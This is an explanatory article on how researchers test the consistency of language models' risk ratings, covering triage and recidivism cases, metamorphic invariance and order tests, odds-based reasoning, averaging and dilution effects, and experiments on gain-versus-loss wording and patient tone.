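# How language models' risk ratings respond to extreme and mixed cases, and what consistency tests can show

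## What a model's risk rating is and how its consistency can be tested

A risk rating is a language model's stated judgement of how risky a case is, such as how urgently a patient needs care, how likely a defendant is to reoffend, or how dangerous a plan is. People already ask general chatbots such questions. Researchers test the answers by changing one thing in a case and checking whether the rating changes as it should.

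In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) sent ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, the case of a 24-year-old man with three days of sore throat and a temperature of 99.5°F (37.5°C) who could still eat and drink. One version gave only his symptoms and history, and the other added a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count. ChatGPT Health rated the version with test results "monitor at home" and usually rated the version without them "see a doctor within 24–48 h".

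Some drop in urgency makes sense, since a negative strep test is evidence against a bacterial infection. But the physicians who set the correct answers rated both versions "monitor at home". One pair of answers can't show whether the higher rating comes from a reasonable allowance for an infection nobody had tested for or from a tendency to recommend a doctor whenever a message contains no measurements.

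### The forms a rating takes

ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department). Other category scales have more steps, and on some a higher rating means less danger. The prompt in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), for example, defines six levels, from 1 (a life-threatening problem) to 6 (a non-issue).

Numerical scores often have looser meanings than letters, even though they look more precise. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to score the risk of a proposed action from 1 to 5, without defining each number in detail. A 3 from one model may not mean the same as a 3 from another, so the researchers treat the scores as model outputs rather than validated measurements. This is less of a problem for a consistency test, which compares the same model's scores on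 two slightly different cases.

A model can also reply with a probability. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, models had to state probabilities of allocating a medical resource to each of two people. This is more a decision about risk than an estimate of it. Because probabilities must be arithmetically consistent, testers can spot some errors without an expert.

Most real users ask for none of these and get free text, which then has to be scored. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, had a second model read each reply and assign it to one of four actions: ask for more information, self-care or monitoring, non-urgent care, or urgent care. The second model did not see the correct label, which keeps it from grading generously, but it can still misread a reply. Some replies fit no single level. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures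 Arise?*, quote a reply telling a patient with symptoms of high blood pressure to go to the emergency room if the reading is above 180/120, to a clinic the same or next day if it is between 140 and 180, or in one to two weeks if it is lower. Two judge models that could choose only from A to D both recorded this as B, "see a doctor in a few weeks". When the researchers added a category for deferred answers, both judges moved the same reply there.

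### Likelihood and severity

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A 1% chance of a harm of size 100 and a 50% chance of a harm of size 2 both give an expected harm of 1, though few people would treat them alike. Whatever the method, if a tester adds a detail to a case and the rating rises from 2 to 4, the rating alone doesn't show whether the model now treats the harm as more likely or as worse.

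Rating tasks differ in how much they depend on likelihood and how much on severity. The probability that a defendant will reoffend measures only likelihood, so 30% is the same figure whether the expected offence is shoplifting or assault. A triage level combines both with a judgement about time, because a serious illness is not a triage emergency if no treatment this week would alter it.

A tester can separate likelihood from severity by varying one and holding the other fixed. In each of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the possible benefit and downside stay the same while the chance of the good outcome is set to 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Differences in the risk score across these levels can then reflect the likelihood but not a change in the stakes. A tester could also ask the model to rate likelihood and severity separately.

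### What goes into the prompt

A model always receives a case within a prompt that also contains instructions and an answer format, the form in which the model must reply. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prints a typical prompt in full. Its system message (standing instructions that precede the user's text) assigns the model the role of a clinical decision support system and requires yes-or-no answers. The user message has a slot for the patient's case, followed by questions about whether the patient should manage at home, should come in to be seen, and needs a test, referral or other medical resource. Only the text in the slot varies. A perturbation is a controlled change to one feature of a case or prompt, with everything else fixed.

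Instructions in the prompt can bias a model's risk ratings. The prompt in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tells the model to choose the higher-risk label whenever it is uncertain between two neighbouring ones, and to escalate sooner for infants, elderly patients and pregnant women. A model that follows these instructions will give borderline cases the higher rating. Readers who take those ratings as the model's own estimates of danger will think it is more alarmist than it is.

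Testers can also change the answer format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues kept the clinical text byte-for-byte identical and only added or left out a block of 50 to 60 tokens (words or pieces of words) that asked for a single letter. If the rating shifts under that change, the facts about the patient can't be the reason. A shift that comes from wording, layout or answer format is a prompt artefact, while one that comes from facts bearing on the risk is sensitivity to evidence. Earlier turns of a conversation are also part of the prompt, which is why *Same Facts, Different Updates* compares models whose prompt includes their answer to the first version of a case with models whose prompt doesn't.

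The same prompt can produce different ratings because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. Setting it to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it, because details of hardware and implementation can still alter the output (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*).

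This repeat noise can be mistaken for the effect of an edit. Suppose a model answers C in 70% of runs on one fixed prompt and B in the other 30%. Two runs of that prompt will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a tester who sends the original case once and an edited version once would see a "change" that often even if the edit did nothing. Taking the majority of three runs for each version, as Gourabathina and colleagues did, would only reduce this to about 34%. The direct remedy is to measure the noise, as Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) did in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* by sending chatbots the identical message two more times.

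### Reference labels and why experts dispute them

To tell whether a rating is wrong, a tester needs a reference label, which is the rating that experts or guidelines assign to the case. A model under-triages when it recommends less urgent care than the label, and over-triages when it recommends more. The labels usually come from a small panel. Ramaswamy and colleagues had three physicians rate each case independently with access to clinical guidelines, and *Sense and Sensitivity* uses the majority vote of three raters.

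Panels disagree, often for good reason. Urgency is continuous but the scale has steps, so some patients fall near a boundary. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote half of their 60 cases to be "edge" cases, in which two neighbouring levels are both reasonable. In 24 of these, the choice is between seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department, which is a significant difference for the patient.

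Larger panels give an idea of how common the disagreement is. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate 112 psychiatric cases on a four-level scale, with five to eight ratings per case. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level about 63% of the time. The researchers classed 62 cases as clear, meaning that at least 75% of the ratings agreed. In another 48, the ratings were split between two neighbouring levels, with at most one rating elsewhere, and in the remaining two they were more scattered. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students answered yes-or-no treatment questions. Their agreement was between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means unanimity. The lower agreement may partly reflect the students' inexperience.

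A doctor may also decline to rate a case. A clinician who reviewed model answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues would not assign any level to a case with the reference label "monitor at home", reasoning that only time would show whether the symptoms were subsiding. If a model's rating differs from the label on such a case, the rating is not clearly wrong.

### Testing a relation between two answers

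Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. They call a means of deciding whether an output is correct a test oracle, and many programs have no practical oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test such programs without one. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network of two-way links. It is hard to check that the path it returns is the shortest, but the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester runs the program again with the endpoints swapped. If the two distances differ, the tester knows the program has a bug without knowing the true distance. The method is called "metamorphic" because new test cases evolve from old ones.

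To test consistency, a tester generally chooses a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and checks whether the two outputs stand in the required relation. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes this as a switch from asking what the correct output is to asking how the output should change when the input does. This is useful because testers can use one relation to check any number of input pairs without labels.

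If f(x) is the risk rating of case x and f(x′) is the rating after a change, an invariance test requires f(x′) = f(x). *Sense and Sensitivity* gives the example of a post from a 28-year-old former smoker whose arms sometimes ache after sneezing. The original ends with "Should I be worried?!" and the reworded version with "I'm not sure if I should be worried?" The symptoms, age and medical history are the same in both, so the recommendation should be too. Invariance tests also cover frames, which are different wordings of the same fact, such as an "80% chance of success" and a "20% chance of not succeeding".

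An order test, also called a monotonicity test, requires f(x′) ≥ f(x) when x′ is strictly worse than x and higher numbers mean more risk. Hua and colleagues discuss a user who writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" If the user then reports weakness on one side of the body, a warning sign of stroke, the advice should become more urgent and must not become less urgent. The best response to the first message is to ask for more information, but that response has no place on the scale from mild to urgent. So the tester has to require a provisional urgency level from the model or start from a message that already supports one.

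Order tests work best when the worse case is the original case with one fact added. Weilnhammer and colleagues built 28 groups of matched psychiatric cases, each with one case at each of four urgency levels. But a model wrote each case separately, so neighbouring cases in a group can differ in more than severity.

When ratings are probabilities, an exact-relation test can check whether two or more of them satisfy a required equation. For example, the probability that a defendant reoffends within a given period and the probability that the same defendant does not must add to 1.

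The relation to test can depend on the answer format. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing with a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent" should leave the label unchanged. If the program instead gave a score from 1 to 5, the score could properly rise, so the tester would need an order test.

Satisfying a metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness, but a weak one on its own. A model that rated every patient "urgent" would pass every invariance test and every order test as defined above, because its rating never changes. A failed test is more informative, provided the gap exceeds the noise between repeated runs, the tester was right about what should change the rating, and the edit did not accidentally change the meaning.

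### Extreme and mixed cases

An extreme case has evidence that puts it at the top or bottom of the rating scale, such as a stroke or a mild cold. Mistakes at the top are the most dangerous, and experts will often agree more easily on a textbook emergency than on a patient near a boundary between ratings. Extreme cases also reveal scale compression, in which a model's ratings for high and low cases are too close to the middle.

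The direction of errors at the ends of a scale, however, shows nothing about compression, the pull of ratings towards the middle. An emergency can't be over-triaged, because no higher level exists, and a case that belongs at home can't be under-triaged. Suppose a model has no pull towards the middle but occasionally slips one level up or down at random. Its errors on intermediate cases would go both ways, while every error on an emergency would be an under-triage. The frequency of errors shows more, because random slips would produce fewer errors at the ends than in the middle. Half the slips at the ends would be towards a level that doesn't exist, so the rating would stay the same. An order test is also limited at the top of the scale, where a case already rated an emergency can't be rated higher when the patient gets worse.

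A mixed case contains some evidence of high risk and some of low risk. One of Ramaswamy and colleagues' patients is a 36-year-old man with asthma who is still wheezing after four uses of his rescue inhaler. His blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised, an early sign that he isn't moving enough air, yet he can speak in full sentences. The strength of each piece of evidence can be measured by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the danger is real divided by its probability if it is not. The ratio is above 1 for the carbon dioxide reading and below 1 for the full sentences. A case is extreme when its evidence as a whole supports an extreme rating. This mixed case is also extreme, since the physicians labelled it "emergency".

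Mixed cases are useful because a model can do well on one-sided cases by reacting to a single alarming or reassuring phrase. When the evidence conflicts, a model that does this gives different ratings depending on which phrase it reacts to. A tester can remove the reassuring fact, then restore it and remove the worrying one, and compare the ratings to see how much each fact affects them.

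## Which changes to a case should move its rating

To decide whether a change to a case moved its rating correctly, a tester needs a rule that the true risk must obey, even if nobody knows the true risk. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give such rules a general form. If some inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, then the correct answers to them must stand in a relation Q. A model f is consistent with the rule if its own answers do the same:

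P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A consistency test relies on a rule of the form "if P, then Q". For example, P could be "both prompts describe the same patient" and Q "both ratings are equal". A person must be able to check P and Q without knowing the correct ratings. If P can hold while the correct ratings violate Q, the test will count correct ratings as errors.

### Invariance, order and exact relations

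In practice, an invariance test allows a small margin ε for variation between repeated ratings of the same case, so the rule becomes |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε. The test assumes that the edit neither adds nor removes anything that bears on the risk. Rewording can easily violate this assumption. For example, an engineer would treat "a strong smell of gas" differently from "a smell of gas". Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each of 104 forecasting questions and filtered out the invalid ones by hand, but they concede that some of the remaining paraphrases may still describe a different event.

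An order test checks that f(x′) ≥ f(x), so the tester must know that x′ is at least as risky as x. Sometimes this follows from logic alone. A football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Similarly, a gas leak somewhere in a flat is at least as likely as a leak in its kitchen. But most orders in risk rating depend on knowledge of the subject. For example, it takes medical knowledge to recognize that weakness on one side makes dizziness more alarming. If the tester is wrong about the order, a model that rates both cases correctly can fail the test.

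Exact-relation tests assume more about the answers. The simplest is negation, f(A) + f(not A) = 1, which applies only if the ratings are probabilities and the two questions cover every possibility without overlap. For example, the negation of "over half of the US Senate will be women" has to include the case where exactly half are women. Triage levels can't be tested this way, because a B and a C have no defined sum.

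Exact relations also let a tester measure how badly a model fails. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) defines a violation metric as a number that is zero exactly when the relation holds. For negation, Fluri and colleagues use |P(A) − (1 − P(not A))|. A model that assigns a 60% chance to a leak and a 60% chance to no leak has a violation of 0.2. Across 175 pairs of questions, the violation exceeded 0.2 in 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4.

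They also tested Bayes' rule, P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A), where P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B happens. GPT-4 improved much less on its predecessor here, with strong violations in 58.8% of 51 sets of questions, compared with 68.6%. Fluri and colleagues take this to suggest that more complicated checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. The Bayes metric is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 counts as 0.2. This makes the Bayes figures look worse than they should beside the negation figures, though the comparison between the two models is fair.

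### When one case is worse than another

Many pairs of cases have no fixed order. Suppose one flat smells strongly of gas but its detector is silent, and another smells faintly of gas but its alarm is sounding. Each is worse in one respect, so an order test can't require either rating to be higher.

Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, give precise conditions for models that score credit or recidivism risk from a table of features. Their basic condition, individual monotonicity, requires that the risk score not fall when one harmful feature increases and all the others stay the same. For instance, an extra late payment must not lower a person's predicted probability of default. This condition ranks two cases only if one is at least as bad as the other in every respect.

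A tester can order more cases by ranking the features themselves. If m is the number of past misdemeanours (lesser offences) and k the number of past felonies (serious ones), Chen and Ye require

f(m + 1, k) ≤ f(m, k + 1) for every m and k.

Strong pairwise monotonicity requires one more felony to raise the score by at least as much as one more misdemeanour would. A record of two felonies must therefore score at least as high as a record of one felony and one misdemeanour, a pair that the basic condition leaves unordered. Together, the two conditions order a pair of records whenever one has at least as many felonies and at least as many total offences as the other. They set no order between a record of four misdemeanours and a record of one felony.

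A weak version makes the comparison only when both features start at the same value. Chen and Ye use it to compare late payments from the last two years with older ones. A recent late payment should generally count for more, but a tenth recent one may add less than a first old one.

Researchers trained several models on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. One model satisfied the basic and weak conditions but not the strong one. Offence history added 0.50 to its score for a defendant with one felony and one misdemeanour, but only 0.37 for a defendant with two felonies. The gap was larger in a model with no conditions imposed, which added 0.65 for one of each and 0.37 for three felonies. Error rates did not reveal the problem. The two models misclassified 33.5% and 34.1% of defendants, and a model built to satisfy the strong condition misclassified 34.3%.

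The felony rule less clearly belongs in a recidivism score. The score estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, and a person with a string of petty thefts may well be more likely to do so than a person with one grave crime. Chen and Ye defend the rule on grounds of justice, since a felony is the more serious offence, and it is easier to defend as a requirement for how a system treats people than as a claim about probabilities. Their argument from incentives is better because it doesn't depend on the true probabilities. If a payment two months late hurts a credit score less than a payment one month late, a borrower who is already a month behind gains by waiting.

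### A gas smell in odds

An order test checks only the direction of a change, while likelihood ratios also give its size. *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* (Lopes, 1981) gives Bayes' rule in terms of odds, which is the easiest form to use. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence.

In an example with invented figures, a flat has a 10% chance of a gas leak, which is odds of 1:9. The tenant then reports a strong smell of gas. If tenants report such a smell in 90% of flats with a leak and 10% of flats without one, the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds become 9:9, which is a 50% chance of a leak.

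Suppose the tenant adds that the last gas bill was a little higher than usual, a weak sign of a leak with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds rise from 1:1 to 1.5:1, or 60%. If the tenant instead reports that a working gas detector has stayed silent, and that fact has a ratio of 1/4, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:4, or 20%. With both facts, the odds are 1 × 1.5 × 1/4 = 0.375, or about 27%, whichever fact comes first. The tenant's favourite colour is equally probable with and without a leak, so its ratio is 1 and the rating stays at 50%. An invariance test that adds an irrelevant fact like this one checks that the rating doesn't change.

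The same evidence moves a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. A likelihood ratio of 9 raises a probability of 10% to 50%, but raises 90% only to 98.8%. A small movement near the top of the scale therefore doesn't show that a model ignored the evidence. A coarse scale can also hide movement. If each step on a scale of 1 to 5 covers 20 percentage points, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 can move a case from 41% to 51% and leave its rating at 3. The order test therefore requires only that the rating not fall.

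An urgency rating could properly stay at its maximum throughout, since even a 20% chance of a gas leak is ample reason to call the emergency line.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. Among flats with a leak, the smell must be equally common whether or not the bill is high, and the same must hold among flats without a leak. Suppose the caretaker calls to pass on what the tenant said. A rater that treats this as a second report with a ratio of 9 moves from 50% to 90%. The correct rating is still 50%, because the caretaker would have passed on the report whether or not there was a leak. A neighbour who smelled gas without having spoken to the tenant would be better evidence, but perhaps with a ratio below 9, because both people might be smelling the same blocked drain. If the neighbour's report has a ratio of 2 once the tenant's is known,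 the chance of a leak is 67%.

### Raters that average

The psychologist Norman Anderson found that many kinds of human judgement follow an averaging rule. Each piece of information has a value and a weight, and the judgement is the weighted mean of the values. Lopes contrasts this with Bayes' rule. An average can't be more extreme than its most extreme component, but several pieces of evidence that agree should often justify a more extreme rating than any of them would alone.

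In the flat example, an averaging rater gives each message the rating it would deserve by itself, starting from 10%, and then takes the plain mean. The strong smell alone deserves 50% and the higher bill alone deserves about 14%, so the two together get 32%. Adding the higher bill to the strong smell therefore lowers the rating from 50% to 32%, even though the bill is evidence for a leak.

| Message added to the strong smell | Correct rating | Rater that multiplies every message | Rater that averages |
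| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas bill higher than usual | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| Working detector silent | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Tenant's favourite colour | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Caretaker passes on the tenant's report | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Changing the weights changes the averager's ratings but not whether they rise or fall, unless a message gets no weight. A tester who adds only contrary evidence, like the silent detector, can hardly tell the two raters apart, since both ratings fall by similar amounts. Adding weak evidence that points the same way as the existing evidence separates them, because the averager's rating falls while the other rater's rises.

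The averager does better in the last row. *To Bayes or Not to Bayes?* examines the two methods in people who received forecasts from two or three advisers, some of whom had seen the same clues. Averaging the forecasts gives too moderate an answer when the advisers have separate information, but it protects against counting shared information twice. So a rater that averages makes its errors where the evidence is independent, rather than being worse at handling evidence in general.

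Lopes ran two experiments on whether people average evidence. Students played a machinist deciding what was wrong with a milling machine. In one experiment, with 39 students, the machine made either 75% large parts or 75% small parts, and each student saw two samples of ten parts, giving a rating after each. When both samples pointed to the same fault, the second should always have increased the student's confidence. It did so in 92% of revisions when it was the stronger sample, but in only 25% when it was the weaker. The other experiment gave similar results, 86–92% and 29–35% respectively.

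Lopes's explanation is that people start from their current rating and adjust it towards the value of the latest evidence, which has the same effect as calculating an average. This also gives the latest evidence too much influence. After a sample with 1 large part and 9 small ones, followed by a sample with 8 large and 2 small, the students' average rating leaned towards the "large" fault, at 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each large part multiplies the odds of that fault by 3 and each small part divides them by 3. With 9 large parts and 11 small ones in all, the odds are 1:9, so the rating should have been 0.1.

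### The dilution effect

An averaging rater also changes its rating when it receives an irrelevant fact, such as a favourite colour. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes the best-known demonstration, by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley in 1981. People confidently predicted low grades for a student who studied 3 hours a week and high grades for one who studied 31. When they also learned irrelevant details, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved towards the average.

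Tetlock and Boettger repeated the grades task and added one closer to risk rating. Participants read about a psychotherapy patient and rated how likely he was to be a child abuser, from 1 to 11, with 6 meaning no more or less likely than anyone else. Some read only two relevant facts, for example that he had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem. Others also read that he had an IQ of 110, had hurt his back skiing and liked to tell jokes. The irrelevant facts reduced the average distance from the midpoint from 2.35 to 1.45. The distance fell much more, from 2.55 to 0.45, among participants who expected to explain their judgements in a recorded interview. When this group read contrary evidence instead of the irrelevant facts, their ratings averaged 0.25 from the midpoint, so the irrelevant facts had moved them nearly as far.

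Participants' written thoughts suggest why. In the grades task, one participant decided that a cheerful student must be superficial and so would get worse grades. People who expected to justify themselves looked harder for meaning in every detail and found it.

Later work suggests that the dilution effect is less general. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, ran a preregistered version of the grades task with 796 people and found no dilution. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025), with 2,535 people across four studies, found it in judgements of moral character, more robustly for bad people than for good ones. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, attribute the difference to the details experimenters choose. A detail that makes the student seem less like a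 typical lazy student weakens the prediction of bad grades, and one that fits the type can strengthen it.

Dilution may not be a mistake in combining evidence. According to *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, it arises partly because people assume that whatever someone tells them is relevant, and it disappears when they have reason to doubt this. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, participants combined the two pieces of evidence accurately but overrated the relevant piece when it stood alone. If that is right, the "diluted" rating is better than the rating based on the relevant piece alone.

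Weak evidence is a harder problem for order tests, because sometimes it should lower a rating. If a prosecutor presents only one circumstantial witness, a juror may become more inclined to acquit, since a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have presented it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game. A contestant chose one of five hidden sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, to show a judge, and wanted the judge to believe that the sticks' average length was above 5 inches. Of 723 participants, 67% expected the contestant to reveal the strongest evidence available. When these participants saw weak evidence, such as a 6-inch stick, they moved against the contestant, to an average of 34.7 on a slider where 50 was neutral. The other participants stayed at 50.1.

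This is consistent with the rule about likelihood ratios. A 6-inch stick is mild evidence of long sticks, with a ratio above 1, but the persuader's choice to show it is evidence against them, with a ratio below 1. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) derives a similar result without a persuader, showing that if better evidence would have been easy to get, hearing only weak evidence can rationally lower belief. A patient who mentions a "slight headache" implies that it isn't severe, so a tester who adds that phrase to a message with no mention of headaches can't be sure that the rating should rise. Changing "slight" to "severe" in a message that already mentions a headache is a safer test.

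### What passing and failing prove

To catch a rater that never changes its answer, a tester can require a strict rise in the rating when the added evidence is strong and the scale has room for it. Exact relations catch only some of these raters. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation test, since 50% and 50% make 100%, and passes Bayes' rule, since both sides equal 0.25. It would fail a test that splits the possibilities into three, because it would give 50% each to a leak in the kitchen, a leak elsewhere only, and no leak, which adds up to 150%.

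A rater can respond perfectly to evidence and still be wrong about every case. Suppose a rater starts the flat at a 1% chance of a leak, when the true figure is 10%, and then multiplies the odds by the correct ratio for each piece of evidence. It gives 8% after the strong smell, 12% with the higher bill as well, and 2% if the detector is silent instead. Only data on how often such flats have leaks could show that the starting figure is too low.

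Passing one kind of consistency test also doesn't imply passing another. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer the two together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes violations didn't improve. The prompt helped the model satisfy the negation rule more often without making its forecasts more coherent overall.

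When a model fails a sound consistency test, at least one of its answers must be wrong. If it gives risk ratings of 30% and 50% for two descriptions of the same flat, the two errors must add up to at least 20 points. The ratings alone don't show which is further off, so averaging them is only a guess.

Even a very capable system can fail a consistency test. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, on 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the program's evaluations of the original and the rotated or mirrored position differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. In each of those cases, at least one of the evaluations was wrong.

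## Experiments that reword a case without changing its facts

### The same probability as a gain or a loss

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models give the same risk rating when a probability is worded as a gain and as a loss. They used 240 invented scenarios in which someone faces an important decision about health, money, education, a career or a legal dispute. In one, a person is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss version gives "a 40% chance that it will not". A neutral version gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Because the neutral wording still names the good outcome, the researchers mostly compared the gain and loss versions.

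Combining the scenarios with three wordings and four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) produced 2,880 prompts. Two people checked that every version of a scenario described the same decision with the same consequences. Seven models answered each prompt separately at temperature zero. They gave a recommendation (yes, no or uncertain), a risk score from 1 to 5 and a score for their own confidence.

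The recommendation changed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, each covering one scenario at one probability for one model. Only 0.63% of comparisons reversed between "yes" and "no", so a test that counted only reversals would have missed almost all of the changes. Most of the other changes were towards caution. Loss wording turned "uncertain" into "no" 1,301 times and "yes" into "uncertain" 681 times, which together account for 92% of all the changes.

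The risk score was 0.285 points higher on average under loss wording, equivalent to a one-point rise in 28.5% of pairs and no change in the rest. The average score rose for all seven models, by between 0.069 points (Gemini 3 Flash) and 0.729 points (GPT-4o-mini). How often a model changed its recommendations was a poor guide to how much its risk score rose. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their recommendations about equally often (33.4% and 32.6%), but GPT-5's risk score rose by 0.282 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 0.143.

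Three annotators read 140 pairs of replies without knowing which wording had produced each reply, and rated how risky each one made the action seem. Their ratings averaged 3.24 for the gain wording and 3.51 for the loss wording. This gap of 0.27 is almost the same as the gap in the models' own scores.

The gap in the risk score was 0.535 at a 20% chance of success, 0.287 at 40%, 0.209 at 60% and 0.109 at 80%. One possible reason is that the loss wording states the chance of failure, which is a bigger number when success is unlikely. At a 20% chance of success, for example, the prompt gives an 80% chance that the plan won't work. A model that reacted to the size of that number, without fully working out the chance of success, would produce this pattern. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the printed number and the true chance of success always changed together.

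We can learn little about extreme cases from this experiment, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out near-certain outcomes. The gap grew as success became less likely, but it might not keep growing when the chance of success falls below 20%. A 99% chance of failure may look hopeless in either wording, and then the gap would disappear.

### Repeat noise and a standard form

Zhang and colleagues measured repeat noise in three of the models. They rewrote 32 scenarios by hand in a conversational style and sent each model every prompt three times. Two runs of the same prompt gave different recommendations 7.1% of the time. A run with the gain wording and a run with the loss wording differed 34.3% of the time, so repeat noise can explain only a small part of the effect.

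The conversational prompts also showed that the effect did not depend on the original templates. On these scenarios, the recommendation changed in 34.2% of conversational pairs and 36.8% of template pairs, and the average risk gap was 0.363 for both. This gap is larger than 0.285 because GPT-4o-mini, the most sensitive model, was one of the three tested. Results for individual models varied more. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14.1% of conversational pairs, compared with 32.6% in the main experiment, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 32.0%, compared with 22.8%. The main experiment used many more scenarios, so the conversational style may not be the cause. Even so, a single percentage from one set of prompts is a rough measure of a model's sensitivity.

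The researchers removed nearly all the difference by rewriting each probability in a standard form that gives both numbers, such as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome. The rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, and the risk gap fell from 0.363 to −0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This result is unsurprising because the gain and loss versions turn into the same sentence, so the model receives two identical prompts. Any remaining difference must be repeat noise, which is why 6.7% is so close to 7.1%. The rewriting protects users from the wording effect, but the model itself is as sensitive to wording as before. The standard form always puts the good outcome first, which might introduce a bias of its own, and the researchers did not test the opposite order. A person or program must also find the probability in the user's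 message, which is easy for "40%" but hard for "it usually works out".

The researchers got a better test of the model itself by telling the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on those rather than on positive or negative phrasing. Recommendations still changed between the gain and loss prompts in 22.8% of pairs, and the risk gap was 0.154. The models could partly correct for the wording when told to, but their recommendations still changed about three times as often as when the same prompt was repeated.

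### A patient's tone

Gourabathina and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite posts from a medical forum on Reddit and messages in synthetic cancer cases to change how the patients sound. The colourful versions added words such as "really" and "very", and the uncertain versions added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". Five models then answered the yes-or-no questions about home care, a visit and tests. These answers are decisions that depend on risk, not risk ratings on a scale, so a model's estimate of the danger can change without changing its answers.

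To guard against rewrites that accidentally changed the medical meaning, the researchers had three physicians read each original and three read each reworded version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. For each question, they kept only the cases in which the majority answer was the same for both versions. A rewrite that made a mild symptom sound serious would probably have changed the majority answer and been excluded. The researchers then compared each model's accuracy on the original and reworded versions of the remaining cases.

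The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the remaining cases, which numbered between 164 and 202 depending on the question and the tone.

| Model | Colourful: home care | Colourful: visit | Colourful: test | Uncertain: home care | Uncertain: visit | Uncertain: test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −3.0 | −8.1 | −5.2 | −4.1 | −9.4 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −1.0 | −21.4 | −18.8 | +4.3 | −21.8 | −22.8 |
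| MedGemma-27B | −4.1 | +0.6 | +2.6 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.5 | −3.3 | −4.0 | −7.8 | −3.8 | −6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −11.4 | −15.7 | −17.2 | −8.3 | −19.9 | −20.3 |

A 3-point change is only about five or six patients, so the small changes are weak evidence. The drops of around 20 points are much stronger evidence. Random variation between repeated runs is unlikely to explain them, because it should lower accuracy equally on the original and reworded versions.

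Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, for example if a model switches ten answers from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right. MedGemma's small changes in accuracy therefore don't prove that the tone had no effect on its answers, especially as it was right on only 72–75% of the original versions.

The same kind of hedging changed the models' recommendations in opposite directions for different patients. When one patient wrote about stomach pain after a spicy lunch, all five models recommended no test for the original message, but all five recommended one when the patient sounded less sure. Another patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing. When the rewrite changed this to "some difficulty", four of the five models no longer recommended either a visit or a test. The physicians' majority answers stayed the same in both cases.

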